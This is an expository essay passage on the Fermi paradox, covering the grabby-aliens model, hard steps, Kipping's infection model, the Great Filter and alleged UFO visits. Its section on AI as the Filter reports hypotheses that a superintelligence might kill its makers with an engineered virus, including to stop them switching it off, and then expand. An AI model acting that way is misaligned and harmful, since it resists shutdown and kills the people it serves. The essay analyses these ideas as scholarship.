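Travel between galaxies also undermines the 3/n rule, which treats each galaxy as an independent trial. If one civilisation rebuilds every galaxy within hundreds of millions of light-years, neighbouring galaxies will tend to be either all rebuilt or all untouched. The 100,000 galaxies in a survey could all lie in a single region that no such civilisation has reached.

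### The grabby-aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of the universe built around this selection effect. It divides civilisations into loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and quiet ones, which lack at least one of these traits. In the model, the loud civilisations, called "grabby", all expand at the same speed until they meet one another, and no new civilisation like ours can arise inside their territory.

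The model starts from the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 theory that the evolution of a civilisation requires n "hard steps", each of which would take much longer on average than a planet stays habitable. If the average wait for one step is a, the chance of completing it in a much shorter time T is about T/a. The chance of completing all n in sequence is therefore proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation.

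Humanity seems to have appeared oddly early. About 95 per cent of stars outlive the Sun, some lasting roughly two thousand times as long. If their planets can stay habitable for over a trillion years, Hanson and colleagues calculate that fewer than 1 per cent of civilisations would arrive as early as we did. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would put us among the earliest 11 per cent. They propose that grabby civilisations explain our early arrival. Once these have filled the universe, no others can appear, so every civilisation that evolves independently must do so before then.

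The model has three parameters.

| Parameter | Evidence used to fit it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power, n | Timing of events in the Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Time constant, k | The present age of the universe | Within about a factor of two |
| Speed of expansion, s | No alien territory visible in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

The estimate of n relies on the fact that hard steps that all happen to finish in time are, on average, evenly spaced. The Earth has about 5.4 billion years in which complex life could evolve, so e hard steps should leave average gaps of 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. About 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests 3.9 steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5. The power n for a whole galaxy can differ from the number of steps e on one planet, and the estimate used for n is 6, a cautious middle value.

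Robin Hanson and colleagues fit k, which sets how soon grabby civilisations appear, by treating our date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. This does not require humans ever to become one. They compare it to guessing a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, which is informative even if you never jump.

In the model, grabby civilisations already control between a third and a half of the universe by the date a typical one starts, and most of the territories we could see would look larger than the full Moon. We see none, so expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the evidence badly.

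Under these estimates, grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

If loud civilisations develop from quiet ones, the model also limits the number of quiet ones. With n at 6, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every loud one before we should expect even one other to have existed in the Milky Way. For us to expect one to be active there today, the ratio would have to exceed ten million, assuming quiet civilisations last a million years. Critics have read the first figure as a forecast that humanity has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of expanding. Hanson corrects this in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, on Overcoming Bias. If the Milky Way has had no other civilisations, 10,000 is an upper limit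 on the ratio, so our chances could be much better.

### Objections to the model

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. Complex cells and animals may have been unable to evolve until the Earth's surface became suitable for them, and may have needed little luck after that. Humans would then have appeared late in the Earth's habitable period because the planet changes slowly. The paper does not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, but if its proposal is right, the model loses its power law and most of its evidence for a deadline.

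*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends hard steps partly because they are the simplest explanation for why we see no other intelligence. But Hanson and colleagues already use this observation to estimate how fast civilizations expand, so it should not also count as independent support for the power law.

The astronomer David Kipping suggested that we seem early only because planets around long-lived red dwarfs cannot support creatures like us. Hanson replies that ocean worlds may avoid most of the problems of such planets. Kipping also objected that near-light speeds make the theory impossible to refute. Hanson answers that engineers will eventually learn how fast probes can travel. This is a fair reply, since proof that probes cannot survive at half the speed of light would seriously weaken the model.

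Ivliev doubts the assumption that expansion is visible, since quiet expansion would leave little for us to see. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar case, in which civilizations alter the regions they occupy too subtly for astronomers to have noticed so far. We could not then infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky, but astronomers might find faint circular borders between altered and natural regions.

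Walter Barta's objection concerns the model's assumption that we are typical. One version of this reasoning is the Self-Sampling Assumption, which says that you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers. In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Barta (2023) points out that if grabby civilisations fill the universe, most observers should belong to one, but we do not. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* had raised a similar puzzle about civilisations that span a galaxy.

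The choice of reference class can reverse the conclusion, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 1 per cent of observers on their native planets would live as early as we do if there were no grabby civilisations, and 50 per cent if there were. Our early date then favours the model by 50 to 1. But if we also count the members of grabby civilisations, and they outnumber everyone else by a million to one, then under the model only one observer in two million is both on a native planet and this early. The same evidence now counts against the model by 20,000 to 1.

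Hanson and colleagues avoid this by sampling the births of civilisations instead of individual observers. Barta considers this restriction arbitrary, since we could just as freely leave out observers around red dwarfs, and then we would not be early in the first place. Another way out is to suppose that grabby civilisations contain few or no observers, perhaps because unconscious machines do the expanding. This would fit Schneider's suggestion that the most intelligent systems may not be conscious. Barta finds this solution unappealing, but it seems less strange for postbiological expanders than for biological ones.

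### What our existence rules out

A model can leave out hard steps and visibility and use only the fact that nobody has overrun the Earth. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) takes this approach, extending Hart and Tipler's reasoning from the Galaxy to the universe. Kipping defines an "infection" as any self-spreading change that stops a region from producing observers like us. A wave of self-replicating probes is one example. The model's parameters are the rate λ at which infections start in each galaxy, the speed u at which they spread, and the earliest date at which they can start.

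The fraction of galaxies infected by now is

f = 1 − e^(−kλ),

where k (unrelated to the time constant in the grabby-aliens model) measures how much of the universe an infection could have reached. An infection that started a time t ago fills a sphere of radius ut. In a universe that did not expand, adding up these spheres over all possible starting dates would give k ≈ πρu³T⁴/3, where ρ is the number of galaxies per unit of volume and T is the time since infections became possible. Kipping's full calculation includes cosmic expansion.

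Kipping considers two starting dates. The cautious one is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows 2.8 billion years for the oldest known rocky planets to form and 4.5 billion for a technological species to evolve, as on Earth. The other is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which leaves out the time for planets to form.

| Speed of infection | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Share of galaxies that must start an infection to half-fill the universe |
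|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a million |
| Almost light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a billion |

Ten times as many infections would fill 99.9 per cent of the universe, because the chance that a galaxy escapes would fall from 1/2 to (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Our existence might therefore seem to show that infections are rarer than that.

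Kipping explains why this does not follow so easily. Observers like us can exist only in galaxies that escaped infection. By the Self-Sampling Assumption, it is no surprise that we find ourselves in one, even if it is the only one left. Our existence then rules out only an infection that has already reached us.

The rival Self-Indication Assumption gives more weight to theories on which more observers exist. If observers evolve at a rate proportional to λ, their number is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This is greatest when kλ = 1, because a lower rate would mean fewer civilisations and a higher one would leave them too little room. At that rate, the universe would be about 63 per cent full. On this view, our existence is mild evidence that infections occur.

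In Kipping's model, the universe goes from nearly empty to nearly full quickly, so finding it about half full would be a coincidence of timing. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) raises a similar worry about any theory in which civilisations occupy a middling share of the available places. It allows that most regions could be full while ours is still empty, but notes that this is in tension with the Cosmological Principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. Kipping replies that the worry does not apply directly to infections, because nobody would be around to observe a full universe.

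Kipping's model has the advantage of not depending on P6. It does assume that expansion prevents observers from arising, so it sets no limit on civilisations that pass through and leave living planets alone. It also requires travel between galaxies. Without such travel, our existence could rule out only infections that began in the Milky Way.

### Why an empty sky need not be surprising

In the arguments so far, silence is something to explain. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the silence looks surprising mainly because people put single numbers into the Drake equation when they should use ranges.

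Their toy example multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a star produces intelligent life. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average value, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star, and so an expected 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low factors are enough to leave it without civilisations. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls it up. The typical number, measured by the geometric mean, is only about six, and the number in any one galaxy can easily be twenty times higher or lower.

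The real uncertainties are much larger, especially about how often life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord model the rate at which life arises with a median of one start per suitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much chemistry must achieve by chance before evolution can take over, and the odds of finding a molecule by random search fall exponentially with its size. Combined with narrower ranges for the other factors, this gives a mean of 27 million detectable civilisations in the Galaxy but a median of 0.32.

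They then update these probabilities on different kinds of silence. "Alone" here means without another detectable civilisation.

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No Type III civilisation in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
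| No lasting settlement of our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The fourth row assumes a 50 per cent chance that Type III civilisations are possible and a 1 per cent chance that a given civilisation becomes one. Different assumptions about P4 and P5 would change that row.

The weak point is the figure of 50 orders of magnitude, which reflects how little we know and is not a measurement. But the result does not require such wide uncertainty in every factor. With all the other factors set to the most optimistic values in the literature, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy was still 41 per cent. Raising the median rate of life's origin by ten orders of magnitude also made little difference. Avoiding the result would require good evidence that life starts easily.

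The paper makes the argument's overall conclusion more plausible because it implies, before anyone looks at the sky, a good chance that capable agents are absent. It also makes the lack of visible engineering weaker evidence about P4, P5 and P6. If there may never have been anyone within view to build a Dyson swarm, we can learn little from the absence of swarms about whether postbiological minds would want one.

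### Where the Great Filter could be

Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops almost all dead matter from becoming a lasting, visibly expanding civilisation. According to Mills and colleagues, he originally listed nine steps towards such a civilisation, eight in the Earth's past and the ninth an explosion of colonies across the Galaxy. The Filter could be one very unlikely step or several, and it matters a great deal to us whether we have already passed it.

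According to Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008), Bostrom concluded from this that finding complex life on another world would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy and that the Filter lies ahead of us. On this view, an empty sky may be good news if it means that life itself is improbable.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* supports the more hopeful view. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord revise their estimates to account for the silence, the factors they were least sure of change most. The median share of planets on which life begins falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence, while the median lifetime of civilisations falls by less than half. Silence is therefore very weak evidence that civilisations are short-lived. It would be stronger evidence if our uncertainty about the past steps covered fewer than about seven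 orders of magnitude, or if we became far less certain about the later steps.

### Whether AI could be the Filter

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, places the Filter ahead of us. Garrett argues that AI improves much faster than space travel, so nearly every civilisation would face superintelligence while it still lived on one planet. AI-controlled weapons might escalate a conflict into nuclear war. A superintelligence might also see its makers as a nuisance and kill them with an engineered virus. If civilisations last only 100 to 200 years after they become detectable by radio, the Drake equation with optimistic values gives one or two in the Galaxy at a time, which is consistent with the failure of radio searches to find any.

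The failed searches are consistent with AI destroying its makers, but this is weak support because they would also have failed if life hardly ever began. The stronger objection is that the AI would still exist after killing its makers. Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, points out that a hostile AI would be the sort of expanding life that we do not see. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) makes a similar point about Garrett's paper, which accepts that postbiological civilisations would be especially well suited to spread through the Galaxy.

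The 3/n rule shows how much Garrett's theory requires. Suppose AI had destroyed 1,000 civilisations at places and times we can observe. If we see no expanding machines, then at 95 per cent confidence fewer than three in 1,000 of those AIs survived and became visible. AI could be the Filter only if something else stopped practically all of the AIs from surviving and becoming visible.

Lewis's reply fails if the AI dies too. The nuclear war Garrett describes could kill it, since an AI that depends on human power stations and chip factories would not outlast them for long. Garrett's conclusion mentions the end of both the biological and the postbiological civilisation. But this scenario best fits accidents or AI that is not yet very capable. A superintelligence that killed its makers on purpose would have strong reason to wait until it could run the power stations itself.

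The reply also fails if the AI survives but doesn't expand. An AI whose goal can be fully met might kill its makers to stop them switching it off and then need only a few power plants. Staying small fits less well with the motive Garrett suggests, which is that a superintelligence might resent the energy and space that living beings use. An agent that would kill billions of people for their share of one planet's resources is unlikely to ignore the rest of its star's light.

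An AI that expanded close to the speed of light could also remain unseen until shortly before it arrived. In that case AI would not be a filter in Hanson's sense because, even though its makers had died, their lineage would have become a lasting, expanding civilisation.

Lewis concludes that the more confident we are that the Filter lies ahead, the less we should expect hostile, expanding AI to be the main danger. If the Filter lies ahead, many civilisations would have reached our stage, and their AIs should be visible. Someone who thinks such AI is the main danger should therefore place most of the Filter in the past. None of this is evidence that AI is safe. If hardly any civilisation within view has lived long enough to build a superintelligence, the sky would look empty however dangerous superintelligence is.

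## The argument applied to alleged alien visitors

Some people think that alien agents have already reached Earth and that some reports of UFOs (which US officials now call UAP, for unidentified anomalous phenomena) describe their craft. In 2023, Yudkowsky used several steps of the argument to reject this idea, in a statement reproduced in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens*.

1. Minds much more intelligent than ours are possible, and anything that crosses interstellar space would probably have become superintelligent long before.
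2. Known physics allows robots about a micron across, the size of a bacterium, which could do whatever surveillance the visitors wanted. They would not need large vehicles.
3. If the visitors wanted to hide, they would succeed.
4. If they wanted to help us and did not want to hide, people would not be dying of cancer.
5. If they wanted neither, they would have harvested the Solar System for its matter and energy.

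UFO reports describe large craft that people occasionally glimpse, which fits none of the last three cases. Yudkowsky does not claim to know what aliens want, but he argues that very few of the enormous range of possible alien psychologies would lead to this behaviour.

The first step relies on P1 to P3 and on the short-window argument's point that visitors would probably be far older than we are. The last step relies on P4 and P5. P6 is unnecessary here because we can tell without an infrared telescope that the planets are still in place.

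Yudkowsky also bet $150,000 to $1,000 that no one would discover within five years that past UFO sightings had a "worldview-shattering origin". If p is his chance of losing, the bet breaks even when

1,000 × (1 − p) = 150,000 × p,

which gives p = 1/151, or about 0.7 per cent. His own estimate was probably well below that. As a commenter on *Yet more UFO betting put up or shut up* points out, $1,000 makes little difference to someone who owns $150,000, while losing $150,000 would hurt a great deal.

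However, the bet covers only what people discover by 2028. If visitors were here but had a one-in-ten chance of being exposed by then, a 0.7 per cent chance of losing the bet would be compatible with a 7 per cent chance that they were here. Yudkowsky's statement that "you can approximately leave that possibility out of your thinking" is therefore a better guide to his confidence than the odds are.

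### Bodies made of protein

Some people claim that alien bodies have been recovered. If P3 is right, these claims are less probable than claims about machines, because most old lineages would no longer have biological crews. The chance of biological visitors would be a hundredth of the chance of visitors of any kind if only one visiting lineage in 100 still sent such crews, before considering the evidence for a particular body. Recovering a body would also usually require the craft to crash, which would be odd for a lineage that could make the journey.

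In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, Vinding takes the possibility of visitors much more seriously than Yudkowsky does, but agrees that they would probably be artificial or have redesigned themselves.

Yudkowsky has a further reason to doubt biological visitors. He imagines surveillance robots with the strength of covalent bonds, "like bacteria but not with proteins held together by static cling". Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, join the links of a protein's chain, but the forces that fold the chain into its working shape are mostly weaker. Breaking a typical bond between carbon atoms takes about 350 kilojoules per mole, while unfolding an entire protein often takes only 20 to 60, which is why gentle cooking is enough to set an egg.

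"Static cling" exaggerates how weakly folded proteins are held together, since many also have covalent links across the fold. Weak bonds are also useful, because they let an enzyme change shape as it works and let a cell recycle its parts with little energy. The remark about proteins adds little to the case for tiny spies, because bacteria already sense, move and copy themselves at that size.

The remark matters more for bodies, since it suggests that an engineer free to use any material would not build a pilot out of protein. That is convincing for a long voyage through vacuum and radiation, but less so for a device meant to work on Earth, where protein machinery does very well. Visitors might grow a body for use here, and it would still be postbiological. A real alien corpse would therefore be a surprise on Yudkowsky's view, but it would not refute P3.

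### Vinding's reply

Vinding has answered Yudkowsky's statement point by point. One objection is that hiding, helping and harvesting do not cover every possibility. Visitors might usually hide but accept being seen when something else mattered more, such as preventing a nuclear war. They might test our reactions, as biologists test those of other animals, or let us get used to them slowly, as field researchers do with apes. Visitors who cared nothing for us might still leave the Solar System alone, perhaps to avoid attracting other civilisations or for one of the other reasons for restraint.

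Vinding thinks the most plausible motive is to learn how life evolves. A civilisation that expected to meet others one day could learn what they might be like by studying young ones. It would try not to disturb what it was studying, so Vinding gives about a 75 per cent chance that visitors with this motive would not be clearly visible.

These examples show that the list is incomplete, but Yudkowsky had already allowed that a few unlikely goals could produce occasional sightings. The disagreement is about how probable such goals are. They also have to explain why thousands of UFO reports include no clear view that settles the matter, when an ape that watches researchers for decades sees some of them up close.

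Vinding also doubts that tiny robots could do every job, because larger devices might compute more or manoeuvre better. Optics supports this doubt. The smallest angle that a lens of width D can resolve is about 1.22 λ/D, where λ is the light's wavelength. With visible light, a lens one micron wide has to be within about 1.6 centimetres of an object to make out details a centimetre across. To see the same details from 10 kilometres away, it would have to be about 60 centimetres wide.

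Tiny robots could get around this by crawling closer or combining their signals. Even a 60-centimetre lens is much smaller than most reported craft, and it would not have to glow or fly near aircraft. Vinding mentions speculation that an orb one metre across could hold more computing power than all of present-day Earth. If so, visitors would have little reason to bring anything larger for computing.

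### What our existence changes

If visitors had harvested the Solar System long ago, humans would never have evolved. Vinding therefore argues that we should exclude harvesters when we consider who might be near the Earth now. We then have to scale up the probabilities of the other possibilities so that they total 100 per cent.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a species like ours would evolve on 10,000 planets if nobody interfered, and that 98 per cent of visitors harvest everything, nearly all the others stay hidden, and about one in 1,000 is seen occasionally. The table leaves out visitors who would make themselves obvious.

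| | If 10% of planets get visitors | If 99% of planets get visitors |
|---|---|---|
| No visitors | 9,000 | 100 |
| Visitors who harvest everything | 980 | 9,702 |
| Visitors who stay hidden | 19 | 188 |
| Visitors who are seen occasionally | 1 | 10 |
| Planets where a species like ours evolves | 9,020 | 298 |
| Chance that such a species has visitors | 0.2% | 66% |

In the first case, excluding harvesters raises the share of visitors who are seen occasionally from one in 1,000 to one in 20. But the chance of having any visitors falls from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The chance of having visitors who are seen occasionally hardly changes, rising from one in 10,000 to one in 9,020.

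Quiet visitors become likely only in the second case, where nearly every planet gets visitors of some kind. Anyone who initially thinks visits are rare should still think so after excluding the harvesters. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence also favours the first case by about 30 to 1, because that case leaves 30 times as many planets with observers.

Vinding is therefore right that the habits of most aliens are weak evidence about any that might be here now. This removes one reason for dismissing quiet visitors, but it is not a reason to expect them.

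### Visitors who want to be glimpsed

Hanson has proposed that visitors might deliberately remain only partly visible because they want humans to accept their superior status gradually and eventually submit to them. They would show enough to impress us, but not enough to cause panic or give us reasons to hate them.

Hanson also suggests that such visitors would probably be our distant relatives, descended from life that spread between planetary systems when the Galaxy was younger. His model of loud civilisations puts the nearest expanding civilisations that arose independently far away, but a shared origin could explain why the visitors would be nearby when the rest of the sky looks empty.

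Yudkowsky replies that visitors who wanted to change our opinions, and had no rule against interfering, could rewrite our brains. If they wanted to leave us alone, we would appear to be alone. If they wanted status, they would have much better ways to get it than disreputable UFO stories.

A defender of Hanson can answer that the visitors do have rules that allow displays but forbid stronger influence. That is possible, but the rules would then allow a method that has worked badly so far, since many people think less of anyone who reports a UFO. Vinding also does not consider Hanson's explanations among the most plausible.

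Hanson looked for a motive because he thinks some of the reports are hard to dismiss. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, quotes Hanson's estimate that people have reported more than 100,000 sightings since 1940, and that at least a thousand are both well supported and dramatic. Hanson doubts that mistakes or hoaxes could explain most of these. Thorstad objects that Hanson gives almost no argument for ruling out mistakes, which are the usual explanation for sightings of ghosts and Bigfoot. If just one report in 100 combined several mistakes that together made it look convincing, 100,000 reports would include a thousand such cases.

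### The official record

The Pentagon's UAP office, the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), has found no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial beings, activity or technology. Its 2024 review of US government investigations since 1945 found no evidence that the government or private companies have access to alien technology, according to Roll Call's *No evidence of extraterrestrial technology, report finds* (2024).

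*The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (Brown, 2026) summarises AARO's two latest annual reports. The first covered 757 cases. AARO had resolved 49 and recommended closing another 243, all of which it attributed to ordinary objects such as balloons, birds, drones, satellites and aircraft. It archived 444 for having too little information to analyse. The second report, released in July 2026, covered 319 new cases. AARO resolved 114, archived 191 and judged that nine deserved deeper study.

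The US government began publishing UFO files in batches in May 2026. It describes the cases as unresolved, meaning that it cannot make "a definitive determination" about what people saw (Quartz, 2026). The eighth batch, released on 20 November, includes a 1952 CIA report on hundreds of "flying saucer" sightings and a video of an object near a US Navy vessel (Richardson, 2026, *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files*).

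CBS News' *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault for "exotic material"* (2026) describes a contractor's plan, from the same batch, for an underground vault to store "exotic material or tissue". The contractor was still seeking the material, so the plan is not evidence of any alien body.

### How much the reports count for

Several of the most dramatic reports describe objects accelerating far faster than any known aircraft. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* cites a paper that puts one upper bound at 5,370 times the acceleration of gravity. At that rate, a craft would reach the speed of Voyager 1 in about a third of a second. The commenter takes such figures as a reason to doubt the reports. A witness who thinks an object is ten times farther away than it is will overestimate its sideways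 speed and acceleration by the same factor.

Distance is especially hard to judge when little else is visible. *Predictive processing frameworks for perception can explain recent drone sightings* (2025) argues that lights in the sky give observers so little information that they easily see what they expect.

The absence of expected evidence also counts against alien visits. In *I still think it's very unlikely we're observing alien aircraft*, Dynomight lists videos, sightings and rumours of captured craft, all of which would be more likely if aliens were here. Clear close-up footage and a whistleblower who had personally analysed a craft would also be more likely, but neither has appeared. Cameras are now everywhere, yet the footage is still ambiguous. Phones film distant objects badly, however, so the lack of clear footage is weaker evidence against high-flying craft than against Bigfoot.

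Vinding's rough estimates start with a 1 per cent chance that advanced aliens are near the Earth. This is a 10 per cent chance that some civilisation could have reached us, multiplied by a 10 per cent chance that it is here if so. Hanson's starting figure is ten to a hundred times lower. If aliens are here, Vinding gives a 10 per cent chance that they are completely hidden, 30 per cent that they are occasionally visible and 60 per cent that they are obvious.

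Vinding thinks that, without aliens, there would be only a 1.5 per cent chance of people occasionally seeing truly unusual objects. If people have seen such objects, the chance that aliens are here rises to about 17 per cent. If they have not, it falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Vinding leans towards the second description of the evidence, partly because of the 2004 Nimitz incident, in which US Navy pilots reported an object with extraordinary abilities. But AARO's archive shows that many reports would stay unexplained for lack of data even if every object were ordinary. If we know only that some reports remain unexplained and no visitor is obvious, Vinding's other numbers give a chance of about 0.4 per cent. This is lower than the 1 per cent starting point because the evidence rules out obvious visitors but does little to distinguish quiet visitors from no visitors.
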